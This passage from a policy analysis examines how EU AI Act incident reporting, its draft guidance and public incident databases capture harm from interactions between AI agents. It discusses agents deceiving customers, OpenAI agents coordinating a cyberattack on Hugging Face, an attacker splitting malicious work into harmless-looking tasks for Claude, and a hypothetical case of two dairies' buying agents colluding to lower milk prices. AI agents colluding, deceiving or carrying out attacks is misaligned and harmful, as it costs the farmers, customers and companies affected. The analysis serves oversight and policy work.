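Marketplaces are in the best position to detect most of these conflicts, because messages between buyers' and sellers' agents often pass through their systems. They could also look for groups of sellers whose prices always move together. But they earn fees from completed sales, and a report that agents often deceive customers on their site would be bad for business. An outside researcher with access to the same records would have less reason to keep the results private.

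## What incident rules and databases record

A marketplace that found one company's agent had cheated another's would often have nowhere to report the case. The EU's main reporting rule covers only certain high-risk uses of AI, which do not include ordinary trade between companies. Public databases accept more kinds of failure, but failures between agents can be hard to find in them.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

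### Who must report to the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and border management among the high-risk uses. AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts can also count as high-risk.

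The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

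The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the harm. The final deadline for reporting runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, learns of the incident.

Article 55 of the Act places a separate reporting duty on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause large-scale harm. The table compares the Article 73 deadlines with the deadlines for these models given in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

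| What happened | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm on the list | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. If the incident involved an exchange between two agents, this rule protects the evidence from one of them. The other agent's provider has the same duty only if its own system is high-risk and it must also report the incident.

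National authorities must pass any report they receive to the European Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office and the public about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. This case was unusually easy for a regulator because one company had developed the models, run the agents and kept the records.

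### A rule with little to apply to yet

Article 73's start date is formally still 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules it depends on. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves Article 73 unchanged but delays the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' main obligations. Those parts now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems that reach the market before these dates will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly.

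Article 73 therefore seems to have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The amended law does not state this explicitly, but a provider probably could not report on a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply. A lack of Article 73 reports in 2026 or 2027 would not be evidence that conflict between agents is rare.

One change in the Omnibus could help with records split between companies. If one company makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, its reports will usually go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office can order these companies to keep relevant data, and it must publish its decisions when it finds that one has broken the rules. If both companies involved in a failure fall under its authority, the AI Office could therefore hold records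 from both.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and accepted comments until 7 November. It had still not published the final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and does not seem to have done so since.

### Does the draft assume one system and one event?

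In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues, two of whom work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticised the draft for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. They are right about the examples, but the draft defines a cause more broadly than they suggest.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. Indirect causes also count, such as an AI system misreading a medical scan and leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

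This test allows for several causes. If two agents agree on something harmful, and either could have prevented it by refusing, both are causes. If both agents were high-risk systems, both providers would have to report the incident.

The test is harder to apply to larger groups. Suppose harm occurs whenever at least four agents take part in an agreement. If exactly four take part, removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, so all four are causes. If five take part, any four would have been enough, so no single agent passes the test, although together they caused the harm. A regulator could reply that four agents would have caused a slightly different harm, so each of the five might still count as a cause of the harm "in its concrete form". But each provider would have a reasonable argument for not reporting.

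The Commission's examples support the critics more clearly. In each of its four examples of indirect harm, only one AI system is involved, and its error affects a decision about a person.

The complaint about single occurrences is weaker. The Commission's examples of reportable incidents include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity and a biometric system that often misidentifies people. Both patterns build up over many decisions, but each occurs within one system, so the draft gives little help when harm comes from many small actions by different companies' agents.

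Fernández Ashman and colleagues also mention a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attacker divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. They argue that the draft would not clearly make such an attack reportable, because no single task did the damage.

The Commission already quotes better wording in a footnote. This definition, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission could move those phrases into the main text, since it writes that it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible.

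The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended. These definitions may not cover agents that contribute to harm without malfunctioning, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. However, the Commission lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, which might cover an agreement between agents that neither owner had planned.

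### Two dairies and a price for milk

Suppose two dairies are the only buyers of milk in a valley, and each has an AI agent that buys as cheaply as it can. The agents exchange messages about tanker routes and come to agree not to outbid each other. The price falls from 40 to 36 cents a litre. If the valley's 100 farms sell an average of 500,000 litres a year, they lose an average of €20,000 each, or €2 million in total.

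A manager at one dairy then reads the messages and traces the failure to the agents. Even if Article 73 applied in full, the case would not meet its conditions.

| Condition | Does the case meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system is high-risk | No | Buying milk is not a high-risk use |
| There was an incident or malfunction | Unclear | The agents bought cheaply, as instructed, but no one had planned the agreement |
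| The harm is on the list | Probably not | The farmers lost income, but nothing damaged their property |
| The system caused the harm | Yes | The price would have risen if either agent had kept competing |
| Somebody knows | Yes | The manager has read the messages |

Purchasing is not on the EU's high-risk list, so it fails the first condition for incident reporting, and the other conditions don't matter legally. They would determine which incidents had to be reported if the EU added purchasing to the list and changed nothing else.

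The harm condition would then be the main obstacle. The draft treats damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and adds that the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The farmers' 10% loss would not qualify, because their milk can still serve its purpose. They could point out that the Commission also wants authorities to consider people's livelihoods, but that still assumes some loss of or damage to property, and a low price doesn't count as either.

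If the manager's discovery did count, the dairy would have to tell its agent's provider within 24 hours, according to the draft, and that provider would report to the authorities. If the other dairy had bought its agent elsewhere, a second provider might send a separate report, and Article 73 doesn't require either provider to link the two reports.

#### What the proposed changes would fix

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance on Article 73 to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between AI systems, which would help the dairy case meet the second condition. They also want it to cover cumulative and non-physical harm, which would help with the third. Neither change would make the dairies' agents high-risk, because that depends on the Act, not the guidance.

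They also propose letting outsiders, including whistleblowers, researchers and civil society groups, report incidents. The Act already allows people to complain to the authorities, and the AI Office can investigate after a complaint. But a complaint is about a breach of the Act, and the dairies may not have breached it. A separate channel could accept reports of harm even when nobody had broken an AI rule.

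This may be the most useful of the proposals, because it doesn't rely on companies to report conduct that benefits them. A farmer who noticed that the two dairies' offers always matched could report that without knowing how the agents had agreed. Economists who found a pattern like the one in German petrol prices would also have somewhere to report it. Many of these reports would be false alarms, and somebody would have to obtain the agents' messages to identify the real cases.

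Even a blackout might not be recorded as a failure between agents. Suppose an electricity company's agent and a large customer's agent both react to a price change and overload part of the grid. EU law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major disruptions, so the Commission's draft limits AI reports about electricity, water and similar systems to breaches of fundamental rights. The blackout would be reported as a disruption to the power supply, and the agents might be mentioned only in an investigator's explanation.

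Insurance claims could also record losses that companies don't publicise. But Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that insurers including AIG and Great American are looking to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks, which would give companies less reason to document those losses for their insurers.

### Searching the public databases

The OECD's monitor covers incidents, where AI contributed to harm, and hazards, where it could have. Its entries are tied to news articles, and AI writes their summaries and explains how they are classified. The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to accept it and which reports describe the same event. Both mainly collect cases that are already public.

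The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* shows how the monitor handles a well-known case of collusion. Its main labels are:

| Category | Label |
|---|---|
| Industries | IT infrastructure and hosting; digital security |
| Affected stakeholders | Business |
| Harm types | Economic or property; reputational |
| AI principles | Robustness and digital security; safety |
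| AI system task | Reasoning with knowledge structures or planning |

These labels could equally describe a break-in by a single agent. The entry shows no category for interaction between agents, the number of agents or who owned them. Readers learn about the coordination only from the title and text.

A keyword search could still find this entry, because the summary mentions agents that coordinated through a message board, but it would be less reliable for other cases. A search for "agents" may return stories about estate agents, and it would miss an article about two "pricing bots". If 1,000 entries mentioned agents and 20 involved agents with different owners, a researcher would have to read about 50 entries to find each useful one.

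The OECD's definition is broad enough to include failures between agents, so the problem is how incidents are labelled. An editor could fix much of this by recording how many agents were involved, whom each one acted for, whether they communicated and whether their goals conflicted. Researchers could then separate OpenAI's agents, which shared an owner, from agents with different owners, like those of the two dairies. The editor could mark details missing from the news reports as unknown, which would show how often the public record lacks the information needed to test the exposure explanation.

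Even with these labels, the database would not include missed deals, because the OECD's definition requires harm to something like health, property, infrastructure or legal rights. A sale that never happened usually harms none of them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute can also become public through a lawsuit without entering an incident database. Amazon, for example, sued over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the assistant sends screenshots of what the browser displays to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

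Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The case then developed as follows:

- November 2025: Amazon sued under federal and Californian laws against computer fraud.
- March 2026: A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, paused the order before it took effect.
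- 4 August 2026: The appeals court cancelled the order. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the computer fraud law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).
- 10 September 2026: The appeals court left its ruling in place after Amazon asked it to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.
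- 21 September 2026: Amazon filed an amended complaint that leaned on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.
- 1 December 2026: A judge removed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

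The appeals court decided that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, which fits the idea that a shopper is the assistant's principal. But the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, so it did not settle who is responsible when an agent lies or makes a bad deal.

Shoppers and Amazon both want a sale, but a shopper may want the cheapest suitable product while Amazon would rather sell a more profitable one. Amazon's complaint about another company's agent is close to an example of this conflict. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, and objected that such agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Some shoppers might see bypassing those pages as an advantage.

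Amazon also said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. These are reasonable disputes about access and security, but they don't address whether the agent gets its owner a good deal.

In the Perplexity case, the assistant was dealing with a website, so the case is not clearly a conflict between two agents. But Amazon could have brought much the same lawsuit if it had used its own agent to negotiate with the assistant. A researcher looking through court records would then find a case about computer fraud and breach of contract, and might not realise that two agents had been bargaining.

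Other cases are also recorded under different headings. The RealPage lawsuits are about competition law, and the OECD's labels for the OpenAI incident suggest an ordinary cyberattack. A count of only the cases described as conflict or collusion between AI agents would miss them.

Disputes are also more likely to reach court when a lot of money is at stake. One farm in the valley would be unwise to spend €50,000 on a case with an even chance of recovering €20,000. All 100 farms might sue together for their combined €2 million if they found out about the agreement. The court would probably list the case as a buyers' cartel.
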